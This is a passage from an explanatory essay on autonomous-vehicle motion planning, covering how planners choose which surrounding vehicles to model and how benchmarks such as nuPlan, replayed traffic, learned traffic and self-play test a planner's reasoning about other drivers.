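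Other designs keep two stages without dividing vehicles into influencers and reactors. *JAM* (2025) first forecasts each vehicle separately and then revises the forecasts together, and it was more accurate than M2I on Waymo's test of interacting pairs. *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) presents INTraJ, which models both stages within each driver, who first forms a plan by anticipating the others and then makes small adjustments in reaction to them. That seems closer to how C's driver behaves, but such a model still learns from recordings how strongly one driver responds to another. If it learns to copy slightly too much or too little of the car in front, the error compounds with each vehicle, just as a 10% change per vehicle makes the difference between a wave and a ripple. A forecast for C may then look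 fine while the error for the tenth car back is large.

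## Which vehicles can be left out?

A planner has to limit how many drivers it reasons about, because each added driver multiplies the number of joint outcomes. Five drivers who can each brake, hold their speed or accelerate have $3^5 = 243$ joint outcomes, even if each chooses only once. The recordings that Tolstaya and colleagues used typically showed 10 to 32 cars at a time.

Searching for an equilibrium avoids listing every outcome, but it also slows down in heavy traffic. In *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*, Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025) point out that the computing time of common solvers grows with the cube of the number of players, so a game with twice as many vehicles takes eight times as long.

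Engineers therefore choose which surrounding vehicles to model in detail and which to simplify or drop, a step called agent selection. Simplifying is often enough. The lorry far ahead of B can affect A, but A cannot affect the lorry, so A can forecast it once and use that forecast for every plan it considers. Drivers whose behaviour changes with A's plan require most of the computation.

### Assuming that only one driver reacts

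The most drastic simplification is to assume that the AV interacts with one other vehicle at a time. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (Isele, 2019) builds a planner on this assumption for merges where the gaps can be shorter than the car. The planner first picks a gap based on its size, its distance and how willing to yield the driver behind it seems. It also accounts for which gaps would remain if the attempt failed, so it may choose a smaller gap with others nearby over a large one far away.

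Choosing a gap also determines which driver the AV has to deal with. The planner considers two possible responses from that driver, braking or holding speed, and forecasts everybody else as if they would not react to the AV. Testing four possible moves against the two responses took about 0.08 seconds in unoptimised code. If ten surrounding cars could all react, there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of responses instead of two, and the same step would take 512 times as long, or about 41 seconds.

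Isele concedes that the assumption is not strictly true. A real driver may brake because of someone three cars ahead, or change lanes to avoid congestion further on. The planner still compares what the driver does with what they would have done without the AV, and attributes the whole difference to the AV. If C slows down for a reason the planner left out, the planner will count it as yielding.

In simulation, the method merged into very dense traffic. With an average gap of 4.8 m, exactly one car length, merging took 11.2 seconds on average when the planner considered one gap and 10.9 seconds when it also considered a fallback. Considering a third gap made no difference. But Isele did not compare the planner with one that lets two drivers react, and the simulated drivers suited the assumption. Each decided whether to block or yield based only on the AV's sideways position and otherwise followed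 the car in front, so none braked for a vehicle three cars ahead.

### Choosing by distance or collision risk

The simplest way to choose which vehicles to model is to take the nearest ones. This works quite well at the merge, where B and C are each 20 m from A, D is 40 m away and E is 55 m away, measured along the road between the cars' centres. But distance doesn't reflect speed or direction, so a nearby car parked beside the lane ranks above a fast one approaching from 60 m away.

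In *Importance Filtering with Risk Models for Complex Driving Situations*, Puphal, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) compared distance with several measures of collision risk in about 500 simulated situations at a junction, with 30 to 100 vehicles in each. Nobody knows for certain which vehicles matter in such a scene, so they used the most elaborate risk model as the reference. Of the simpler rules they compared with it, current distance agreed least.

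A measure called trajectory distance did much better and still needed little computing. It is the shortest distance between the stretches of road that two vehicles will cover in the next 12 seconds. At 20 m/s, A covers 240 m in 12 seconds, so its stretch ends about 20 m short of where the lorry is now. A car parked in a side street remains far from A's stretch, while an approaching car's stretch may cross it.

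Agreement with another risk model does not show that a rule is safe, and Puphal and colleagues did not test the rules with a planner. Their reference model also considers only collisions with the AV itself, so it cannot account for how E, by boxing D in, makes C less free to slow down.

They also propose applying several filters in order, starting with the one that needs the least computation. In their illustration, three filters reduce 50 vehicles to 15. A simple planner then keeps clear of most of these, a planner that models interaction handles three to eight, and only one or two go into a full cooperative model. This last stage resembles Isele's assumption, but the simpler planners still account for the other drivers.

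### Learning which vehicles affect the plan

A vehicle matters to the planner if it would change the plan, and collision risk only approximates this. Refaat, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a ranking directly on that effect. They ran Waymo's planner in simulation on recorded drives, with detailed models of every road user, and logged how much each road user changed the planned trajectory. This produced training examples from about 54 million planning cycles without human labelling.

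Their model combines hand-chosen measurements, such as speed and time to reach the AV's path, with the output of a neural network that processes a map of the surrounding 80 m by 80 m area. In tests on another 11 million cycles, it ranked one of the most relevant road users first 86.9% of the time, compared with 21.9% for a hand-written rule that mostly favoured whoever would cross the AV's path soonest. The final ranking step takes about half a millisecond for thousands of road users, so the AV can repeat it before every plan. Road users who rank low still get a forecast, from a model that needs less computation.

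These figures measure how well the ranking reproduces the planner's reactions. If the planner never reacts to brake lights five cars ahead, the trained ranking will treat them as irrelevant. The network's map also reaches only 40 m in each direction, so it leaves out E and the lorry, though the hand-chosen measurements still cover them.

For planners that do not log their reasons, Refaat and colleagues suggest comparing the plan made on an empty road with the plan made when a single vehicle is added. This would miss D, which matters because it is close enough behind C to make C less free to brake. Without C, D is just a car 35 m behind A at the same speed. Removing vehicles one at a time from the full scene could reveal D's effect, but *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) points out that if two pedestrians block the AV's path, removing either one changes nothing, so neither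 seems to matter.

### Choosing by mutual information

Tolstaya and colleagues used their conditional model to measure how much two vehicles' futures depend on each other. For A and C, the score is

$$I(A, C) = \sum_\tau p(y_A = \tau)\; D_{KL}\big[\,p(y_C \mid y_A = \tau)\ \big\|\ p(y_C)\,\big].$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The score, called mutual information, is therefore the average amount by which learning A's trajectory changes the forecast of C. In the first merge example, C made room with probability 0.8 if A edged over and 0.5 otherwise. If A is equally likely to do either, the score is about 0.07 bits. It would be zero if C were equally likely to make room in both cases.

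To test the score, the researchers deleted all but the $N$ highest-scoring vehicles and forecast the AV's own trajectory from what was left. They compared this with keeping the $N$ nearest. Selecting by mutual information gave better forecasts only when $N$ was four or less, and selecting by distance was better for larger $N$. The two methods kept quite different vehicles. In one example, selecting by mutual information kept cars ahead and behind in the AV's lane and a few further ahead in neighbouring lanes, while selecting by distance kept cars several lanes away.

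In another test, they kept the low-scoring vehicles in the network's input but did not require it to forecast them. The network's forecast of the AV was better than when it forecast every vehicle, as long as it still forecast at least the three highest-scoring ones. A car's current position can evidently be useful even when a detailed forecast of that car is not.

Mutual information, like the model behind it, does not distinguish correlation from influence. Two cars that brake for the same traffic light score highly even though neither influences the other. Mutual information is also symmetric, so $I(A, C)$ equals $I(C, A)$. A planner that uses it therefore cannot distinguish a vehicle that reacts to A from one that A only has to react to, although only the first needs the more computationally demanding kind of model.

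### How many vehicles a planner needs

Studies that count relevant vehicles usually find only a few. Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022), in *Importance is in your attention*, measured relevance by the weight a forecasting network gives each surrounding road user when it predicts the AV's path. Across 2,000 scenes, the median number of road users with a substantial weight was two, and the maximum was seven. Removing the road user with the highest weight tended to move the predicted path more when that weight was larger (correlation 0.48).

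*SToRe3D* (2026) counts a road user as relevant if the areas that it and the AV will cover in the next five seconds come within about 1.2 m of each other. Scenes have about three relevant road users on average and about 30 at most. When the researchers varied how many road users they passed to a planner, its performance stopped improving at 10 to 20. That is several times the average number of relevant road users, perhaps because a selection has to include extra ones to avoid missing those that matter.

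Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) chose to represent a scene with 20 slots, each for one road user, in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*. Their system, AgentWorld, uses these slots to describe the scene to a language model. Planning errors fell as they added slots and then levelled off. Shuffling the slots so that the contents no longer matched the right vehicles raised the average error in the planned path from 0.27 m to 0.63 m and the collision rate from 0.08% to 0.74%, so the planner was using information about individual vehicles. AgentWorld picks the most influential vehicles from recordings by scoring each one's present state and its movement relative to the AV over the next three seconds, which is short for traffic at motorway speeds.

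GameAD, another system from this year, chooses a separate set of road users to consider for each candidate plan. In *Not All Agents Matter*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute the risk of a collision between each plan and each surrounding road user, assuming the most dangerous of that road user's predicted movements. Only the riskiest few influence the plan. At the merge, C would rank high for a plan to enter the gap and low for a plan to stay in the right lane. Assuming the worst causes fewer problems here than in the planners that freeze, because a planner can take a driver into account without braking.

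GameAD's planned paths collided with recorded road users 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.15% without this module. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from dropping vehicles, because the module also directs the network's attention to those that remain. The recorded road users also could not react to the planned paths.

Any fixed limit on the number of vehicles will be wrong in some scenes. A limit of three would suit the typical scene in these studies but not the busiest. Qiu and colleagues trained a network to choose how many players to include, rewarding it for plans that scored well on the planner's objective and penalising it for each player. It typically removed 50 to 75% of the players. If computing time grows with the cube of the number of players, a game with a quarter of the players takes one sixty-fourth of the time. Their tests used simulated agents and recorded pedestrians,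 so they do not show whether the network would select the right drivers.

An AV can also shrink the game by treating similar road users as one player. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this with pedestrians waiting to cross at the same place, because an AV that is safe for the group is safe for each of them. C and D would be a poor group, since D may pull out when C brakes.

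Averages over ordinary traffic can also mislead at a merge. Hazard and colleagues found that the network gave very little weight to vehicles behind the AV, which is reasonable for a car keeping to its lane. *FactorDrive* (2026) builds this into its training labels by keeping only road users that the front camera can see, within 80 m and no more than 5 m behind the AV. At the merge, this rule would keep B and discard C, D and E, including the one driver whose response decides whether A can enter.

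### What happens when irrelevant vehicles disappear

If a vehicle is irrelevant, deleting it should not change the forecast. Roelofs and colleagues tested this on Waymo's public dataset. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user who influenced the AV at any point. A road user counted as relevant if even one person marked it, so that the rest would be as safe to delete as possible. Only 13% of road users were relevant. They were 28 m from the AV on average, compared with 49 m for all road users.

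The researchers then deleted the other 87% and had several forecasting networks predict the AV's path again. Each network predicts six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Depending on the network, this error rose or fell by 0.07 to 0.23 m in a typical scene, or 25 to 38% of its original size. The change was small in most scenes, but it exceeded 1 m in some and reached 8 m in a few.

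An ordinary accuracy test would barely have revealed this, because the average error rose by only 2 to 8%, depending on the network. For one of the networks, the forecast improved in 43% of scenes, which largely offset the increases in error elsewhere.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes. A network may have learned accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or it may infer where the road goes from the vehicles on it rather than from the map. Nearly empty scenes may also be rare in the training data. Consistent with this last explanation, the average change fell from 0.131 m to 0.051 m when the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 m.

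This is a practical problem for agent selection, because a planner that deletes vehicles before forecasting gives its network an unusually empty road. Keeping those vehicles in the network's input without forecasting them, as Tolstaya and colleagues did, avoids much of the problem. Training can also help. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly removed stationary road users during training, one network's sensitivity fell from 25% to 22% of its original error, and its forecasts became more accurate.

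The labels can miss chains of interaction because the researchers did not expect labellers to trace effects through several vehicles. If the AV was following a queue of five cars, labellers only had to mark the one directly in front as relevant, even though braking by the lead car could eventually affect the AV. Some of the deleted vehicles may therefore have been relevant to the forecast, and a network that changed its prediction when they were removed was not necessarily wrong.

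More recent systems still show both sensible and accidental dependence. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that driving models get better at ignoring irrelevant vehicles as their training data grows. But the models drove worse when the researchers removed all other vehicles, which should have made the task easier. In *Auto-JEPA* (2026), hiding all the moving road users in the camera images changed the system's intended path about three times as much as hiding areas of the same size elsewhere. The effect was larger in 71% of 15,364 samples, but in the rest, hiding other areas mattered at least as much.

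### A distant vehicle can arrive in time

Whether a vehicle is too far away to matter depends on how fast it is closing and how far ahead A plans. Suppose A has slowed to 10 m/s near the end of its lane, and a car in the middle lane is coming up behind at 25 m/s. The car closes at 15 m/s, so over an eight-second planning horizon it covers

$$15 \times 8 = 120 \text{ m}$$

of the distance between them. A planner that ignored everything beyond 80 m would notice this car 5.3 seconds before it drew level. That is enough for a four-second lane change but not for one that A begins two seconds later. Meanwhile a car 30 m away in the far lane, travelling at A's speed, may never come any closer. A limit in seconds therefore makes more sense than one in metres, and Puphal and colleagues' trajectory distance works roughly like this.

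### Braking can arrive through other drivers

A vehicle that A will never catch can still affect A through the drivers between them. If each driver takes about one second to respond, braking that begins eight vehicles ahead reaches A in about eight seconds. The speed of traffic waves gives a similar figure. A wave moving upstream at 15 km/h, or about 4 m/s, meets cars travelling at 20 m/s at a relative speed of about 24 m/s. If there is a car every 24 m, the wave reaches a new car about once a second.

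The same delay limits how far ahead A has to look. If every driver responds only to the vehicle in front, a vehicle more than eight ahead can affect A in the next eight seconds only through cars among the nearest eight that are already slowing. Once A can see a nearer car's brake lights, it gains little from also tracking the lorry that started the braking. The lorry becomes useful again if B hides the cars in between and A can see the lorry over them.

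However, drivers do not always wait for the car in front to brake. D is 15 m behind C at 20 m/s. If C made an emergency stop and D's driver braked equally hard one second later, D would travel 20 m in that second and hit C. Yet Kesting and colleagues note that people often follow at well under a second without crashing. One likely reason is that they look past the car in front. If D's driver sees A's brake lights when C's driver does, both brake at the same time and D keeps its gap. This evidence is indirect, because such drivers also rely on sudden stops being rare, but it is consistent with Isele's remark about braking for someone three cars ahead.

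When drivers look further ahead, braking can skip a driver in the chain and reach A sooner than one second per vehicle would suggest. The braking can also be gentler, since a driver who reacts early does not have to brake as hard. But Qiu and colleagues cite studies of attention in which drivers in dense traffic had difficulty monitoring all the surrounding vehicles at once.

### A distant vehicle can explain a nearby driver

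In the earlier calculation, C eased off after each of A's two nudges. This raised the probability that C's driver was courteous from 50% to 94%, enough to make pushing into the gap worthwhile.

Now suppose that traffic has begun to slow several cars ahead, where C's driver can see it and B has not yet braked. Let there be a 90% chance that this alone would make any driver in C's position ease off both times. In the other 10% of cases, the driver responds only to the nudges. A courteous driver then eases off twice with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8^2 = 0.964$, and a hurried one with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.904$. The probability that C's driver is courteous becomes

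$$\frac{0.964}{0.964 + 0.904} \approx 0.52.$$

The forecast yield rate is now 59%, and A would lose 5.9 points on average by pushing. A planner that leaves out the slowing traffic will mistake caution about the road ahead for courtesy towards A, even if the distant vehicles never come near A and their braking never reaches it.

The selection rules based on distance or collision risk would not keep a vehicle for this reason. A better rule would measure how much the plan changes when the vehicle is added to the planner's input. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) does this for road users hidden from the AV. It compares the trajectories a planner rates as likely when given all road users with those it rates as likely when given only the visible ones. It then ranks each hidden road user by how much revealing that one would reduce the difference. An engineer can calculate these rankings only afterwards,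 from data that includes the hidden road users, but they could serve as training examples, much as the planner's logged reactions did at Waymo.

### Whether influence fades with distance

Control theory offers a more general reason for leaving distant vehicles out. In many networks where each part interacts only with its neighbours, a change at one point affects another point $d$ links away by at most

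$$C\rho^{\,d},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\rho$ is less than 1. Influence then shrinks by a fixed proportion at every link. A controller can ignore everything beyond some distance, and the error from doing so is small and has a known limit.

The condition that $\rho$ is below 1 carries the whole argument. In a lane of traffic, $\rho$ is the share of a speed change that each driver passes on to the next, and string instability means that this share is above 1. The table follows a vehicle that slows by 6 m/s:

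| Share passed on by each driver | Loss of speed after 4 drivers | After 8 drivers | Drivers needed to bring it below 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 7 |
| 90% | 3.9 m/s | 2.6 m/s | 24 |
| 100% | 6 m/s | 6 m/s | it never falls that far |
| 110% | 8.8 m/s | 12.9 m/s | it grows |

When each driver passes on 70% of a change, A can ignore changes that begin seven or more vehicles ahead. At 90% the theorem still holds but is of little use, because A would have to consider 24 vehicles. According to their car-following formulas, C and D both pass on very close to 100%, so at the merge A cannot count on influence fading within the distance that matters. In a network with a single controller, an engineer could fix this by choosing how strongly each part responds to its neighbours, but an engineer cannot choose how the human drivers between the lorry and A respond.

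Delay sets a firmer limit on which vehicles A must model. Even a growing disturbance takes time to pass from driver to driver, so whether A can ignore it depends on how the planning horizon compares with the time per link. Some planners also give less weight to later events. If a planner multiplies an outcome's weight by 0.9 for each second of delay, and each link takes one second, a disturbance that grows by 10% per driver loses only about 1% of its weight per link, since $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. This small loss also comes from the planner's own weighting, which doesn't make a collision eight seconds away any less severe.

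The bound also assumes that small changes have small effects. This is reasonable while drivers adjust their speed within a lane, but it fails when a driver has to choose between two actions, such as D braking behind C or pulling out in front of E. A slight extra delay may make D pull out instead of braking, and E then has to brake hard because of a disturbance that had almost died out.

A can generally leave the lorry out of its model during its own merge. If the lorry brakes just as A starts a four-second lane change, B will not brake for another six seconds, so A can ignore the lorry until the lane change is complete. If the lorry braked five seconds before A starts, B will brake one second into the lane change, when A is partly across the line. The car directly in front of B will already be slowing by then, so A needs to have kept that car in its model.

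## How can a planner's reasoning about others be tested?

Suppose that in a recording of the merge, the car in A's position waited at the end of its lane and C held its speed. The recording does not show how C would have responded if the planner had edged over. This missing information also causes errors in forecasting models, but it is easier to overlook in a test because the test produces a score with or without it.

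Engineers test planners using a substitute for C's driver. They can compare forecasts with what C did in the recording, replay C's recorded motion, or control C with a simple formula or a trained model. Each substitute makes some planners look better than they would with a real driver.

### Comparing forecasts with recordings

The easiest test runs only the predictor and measures its average displacement error, the mean distance between forecast and recorded positions. In the recording where C held its speed, a predictor that has C hold its speed whatever A does gets a perfect score. So does a predictor that would have C ease off if A edged over, because the car in A's position never edged over. The test therefore can't distinguish the two, even though a planner that uses the first may never merge. A predictor that is worse for planning can even score better, as Trajectron++ did when it drew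 on moves that the AV had not made yet.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely forecast error on fixed data tracks driving quality. The study connected eight predictors, from constant velocity to neural networks that use the map, to two planners in a simulator of crowded streets. The simpler planner picks a speed that avoids the predicted collisions, and the more advanced one, DESPOT, plans with a belief state. The driving score averaged how rarely the AV came within 1 m of somebody, how fast it drove and how smoothly. The fixed data came from the same simulator, so differences between real and simulated traffic cannot explain the results.

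On the fixed data, forecast error had no significant correlation with driving quality, and with DESPOT, less accurate predictors tended to go with better driving. When the researchers measured error during the drives themselves, lower error went with better driving, as expected. They call the difference between the two error measurements the "dynamics gap". It arises because each predictor makes the AV drive differently, which changes how the people around it behave and creates situations that the fixed data do not contain. By their calculation, the gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch between fixed-data error and driving quality with the simpler planner, and 70.3% with DESPOT.

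I would not rely on those percentages. They are not shares of a whole, since the same calculation attributes 70% of the simpler planner's mismatch to another factor, forecasting several possible trajectories. The figures imply that the correlation between error and driving quality went from about 0 to −0.77 with the simpler planner and from about 0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. With only eight predictors, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to be significant, so DESPOT's result is not. Good driving could also cause low error, because an AV that keeps its distance has neighbours who are easier to predict. The more useful result is the negative one, that a low error on recordings is no reason to expect good driving.

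The study also found that a predictor's computing time affects driving performance. When the simulator did not wait for the planner, assuming constant velocity took about 1 millisecond and gave a driving score of 0.753. HiVT, a neural network that took 24 milliseconds, scored 0.616. With 30 times as long to compute, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.761 for constant velocity and 0.753 for HiVT.

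### Replaying recorded traffic

In a replay test, the planner drives one car while every other vehicle repeats its recorded motion. Suppose that the planner's car, A, has slowed to 15 m/s near the end of its lane and begins a four-second lane change 15 m ahead of C. The recorded C stays at 20 m/s, so it closes the gap in three seconds and hits A while A is still crossing the line. A real driver could have avoided the collision by braking very gently, at about 0.8 m/s². Replay therefore gives a lower score to a planner that correctly predicts C would let it in than to one that stays in its lane.

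The error reverses if the recorded driver did merge. C then makes room at the recorded moment whatever A does, so a planner that ignores C still finds a gap. The planner that Liu and colleagues tested on recordings from Highway 101 had this advantage.

Replay is one of three tests in the nuPlan benchmark, which uses 15-second scenarios from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares a range of planners on all three. The open-loop test compares the planner's intended trajectory with what the human driver did over the next eight seconds. In the other two tests, the planner drives. The other vehicles replay the recording in one test and follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula used above for C and D, in the other. The scores for these two tests combine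 progress, comfort, speed and time to collision, and a collision that is the AV's fault usually reduces a scenario's score to zero.

| Planner | Open loop | Replay | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, driving the AV | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Open, learned, ignores all other vehicles | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN, learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
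| The human driver's recorded trajectory | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score among the planners. It is a small network whose only inputs are the centre line of the route and the AV's own recent motion, so it cannot detect C. It scores well because most human driving consists of following a lane at a predictable speed. When it controls the car, its small errors accumulate until the car leaves the road.

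### The planner that led without changing lanes

Dauner and colleagues' planner, PDM-Closed, uses the IDM formula with five target speeds and three positions in the lane to generate 15 candidate trajectories. It forecasts that every other vehicle will keep a constant velocity, simulates each candidate for four seconds, and picks the one with the best score. If that trajectory leads to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes as hard as it can. Removing the forecasts lowered its score in IDM traffic from 92 to 86, so even crude predictions helped.

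PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. It adds a learned correction to a base planner's trajectory. This correction applies only after the first two seconds, which are the only part nuPlan's controller uses. The correction doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, without changing how the car drove.

These results are good evidence against open-loop scores but weaker evidence that rules are enough for mixed traffic, because neither version can change lanes. At the merge, PDM-Closed would follow its lane to the end and stop. It could still lead the benchmark because few scenarios required a lane change, and Dauner and colleagues note that attempted lane changes often ended in a collision while the car was between lanes. PDM-Closed also scores its candidates with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's, so it optimises almost exactly what the benchmark measures.

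### Traffic that follows a formula

IDM traffic favours planners that cut in over planners that first test how a driver will respond, because an IDM car does not react to anything outside its lane. At the merge, a planner might have A indicate and move towards the line twice to find out what kind of driver C is. C would not respond either time, so the planner would lower the probability that C is courteous from 50% to 6%, and wait. A planner that cut in without testing would do better, because C brakes the instant A is in front of it and never speeds up to keep A out.

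Dauner and colleagues describe these formula-driven cars as unrealistically passive. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows one forcing its way through a junction as if the AV were not there. Both descriptions fit the formula, since the same car yields to a vehicle in its lane but ignores one that is about to enter it. This may explain why BIBeR, the planner in which vehicles take turns to respond, beat a constant-velocity planner among learned drivers but narrowly lost to it among drivers who followed a formula.

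IDM traffic is still the standard on nuPlan. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compiled published scores in November and added planners built from textbook methods. The "hard" set contains scenarios that were difficult for PDM-Closed.

| Planner | Standard set, IDM traffic | Hard set, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 92.9 | 82.0 |
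| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best textbook planner | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| PLUTO, learned with added rules | 89.7 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner, learned only | 82.8 | 69.2 |

On the standard set, a rule-based planner from 2023 is still within a point of the best planner in the table. Scores have changed mostly on the hard set, partly for simple reasons. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a purely rule-based planner that scores 80.5 on that set, and attributes its lead over PDM-Closed to its ability to change lanes and plan a new route rather than to sophisticated reasoning.

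Planners that do well on nuPlan can still do badly in scenarios that require more interaction. *Mosaic* (2026) describes interPlan as an extension of nuPlan that focuses on highly interactive and unusual scenarios. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports that its planner's average score across six nuPlan settings is 85.6, but its score on interPlan is 38.4.

The ranking of planners also changes with the simulator. Look tested the textbook planners on HUGSIM, which renders camera images from reconstructed real drives and inserts extra cars. The planners had to rely on the imperfect perception of UniAD, a learned driving system. The best of them scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's own planner, though it scored only 84.0 on nuPlan's standard set. It did better than UniAD's planner with stationary and oncoming cars, but not with cars that steered at the AV.

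Planners that learn by copying human drivers tend to score lower when other vehicles react to them. The Diffusion Planner, a neural network trained this way, scores 89.9 in replay and 82.8 in IDM traffic. *DriveMLP* (2026) suggests that such planners learn patterns that hold only while everyone follows the recording. In recordings where people merged, for example, C may nearly always have begun to slow first. A planner that has learned to wait for C to slow will wait indefinitely if C slows only in response to the merge. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the problem of learning from merges that people chose to make.

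### Traffic learned from recordings

Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into trajectories. The model updates the traffic ten times a second, so its cars can respond to what the AV has just done. They can also change lanes or nudge past one another, which IDM cars cannot. On the hard set, the order of the planners changed:

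| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF, learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| The human driver's recorded trajectory | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The last row gives the best reason to use the learned cars. The human's trajectory is the same in both columns, and it suited the real drivers around it. It scores 17 points more among learned cars than among IDM cars, which suggests that the learned cars behave more like those drivers. In 8-second simulations, learned cars also matched the recorded distribution of times to collision much more closely than IDM cars did.

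Peng and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is now fairer to learned planners. They may be right, but the traffic model and the Diffusion Planner are the same kind of network, which may help the planner, much as PDM-Closed may have benefited from traffic that used its own formula. Finding out would require a comparison with real drivers.

The software scores each vehicle by its distance from the AV and its difference in speed and heading, then lets the highest-scoring vehicles react and replays the recorded motion of the rest. At the merge, all the vehicles have the same speed and heading, so their scores depend only on distance. If two vehicles are allowed to react, the software picks B and C. When C slows for A, D stays at its recorded speed and hits C. A test like this cannot show how a merge affects the cars further back.

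Even if every simulated car reacts to the planner, the cars may yield too readily. People in the recordings may have merged mostly in front of courteous drivers, and traffic trained on those merges will then yield more often than real drivers would. A planner that always pushes in could do well in the simulator and badly on the road. If engineers train the planner's forecasts on the same recordings, the forecasts and the test will agree, so the results will not reveal the error. Matching the overall statistics of real traffic does not help, because those statistics come from the same selective merges.

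Konstantinidis and colleagues built a model to forecast traffic, but its simulated drivers could also surround a planner in a test. The model trains two networks against each other: one drives, and the other learns to distinguish its driving from recordings of 36,279 vehicles at 11 locations. The driving network is rewarded when the other classifies its driving as human. At first the simulated cars drove straight off the road, because the reward was usually negative and leaving ended the penalties. Adding a constant to the reward fixed this. Only 0.23% of cars then left the road within ten seconds, compared with 5.88% under a model that copied recorded actions.

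The finished drivers notice only what is within 30 m of them. At the merge, A is 20 m ahead of C and B is 40 m ahead, measured between centres, so C would notice A but not B. An engineer testing A in this traffic would therefore not see C react to B's braking until B was within 30 m of C.

### Training and testing by self-play

In self-play, copies of one program learn by driving among each other, without recorded driving data. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play on an unusually large scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. Over a full training run, the copies drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. The run took under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors and cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km.

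One network of about three million parameters controls every road user. Each copy receives rewards for reaching its goal and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh movements. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary randomly between copies, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each copy has access to its own weights but not the others', so it cannot rely on other road users sharing its priorities. This is an advantage over planners that use one reward function for every driver.

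The policy scored 93.8 on nuPlan's standard set with IDM traffic, higher than the planners in Look's table, though it had not trained on nuPlan. It collided in 15 of 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all 15 and blamed none on the policy. Nine began with faulty data, such as another road user inside the AV's outline. In four, pedestrians following their recorded tracks walked into the car, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. If they are right, the benchmark can no longer be used to find this policy's mistakes in avoiding collisions.

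In a longer test among copies of itself, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But the comparison is weak evidence of how the policy would perform in mixed traffic, because the researchers set every copy to drive safely, and none was hurried, drunk or distracted.

The paper describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers" in the benchmarks, but no person responded to anything the policy did. In nuPlan's reactive test, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other cars, which start from recorded positions.

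To test the separate question of whether the copies resemble people, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the policy on Waymo's benchmark for realistic simulated traffic. It scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving, 0.66 for the best learned model in the comparison, and 0.50 for a simulation in which every vehicle stands still. The policy's score is therefore about halfway between those of stationary vehicles and human drivers. It did worst on speed, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.56 for recorded humans, and did well on avoiding collisions.

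At the merge, copies that train together could all settle on one equilibrium of the two-by-two game, such as letting the car from the ending lane go first. A would then push, every simulated C would yield, and the test would record no collisions. Real drivers have not trained with A, and some of them do not yield. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It adds a reward for driving that a model trained on recordings would consider likely.

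*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that policies trained on 100 maps by self-play alone had at-fault collisions in 28.9% of tests with IDM traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced this to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Training on 50,000 maps without any human data reduced it to 3.8%. Map variety evidently prevents more collisions with IDM cars than human data does, but these tests don't measure whether people would find the policy's driving easy to interpret.

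### Waymo's reference driver

Simulated drivers can also serve as a benchmark for the AV. In June, Waymo (2026) announced one called ReD (Reference Driver) in *Introducing Waymo's New Reference Model for Human Collision Avoidance*. ReD, developed with Delft University of Technology, represents how a careful, competent human driver avoids a crash, and Waymo compares its own software's collision avoidance against it.

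ReD models driving as minimising surprise. As a situation develops, it updates its beliefs, including those about what other road users intend, and then brakes, swerves or does both. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, mainly predicted when an attentive driver would react. ReD also predicts which manoeuvre the driver would choose, and it can slow down early to avoid a conflict. Because ReD needs no human labelling, Waymo expects it could run through thousands of scenarios.

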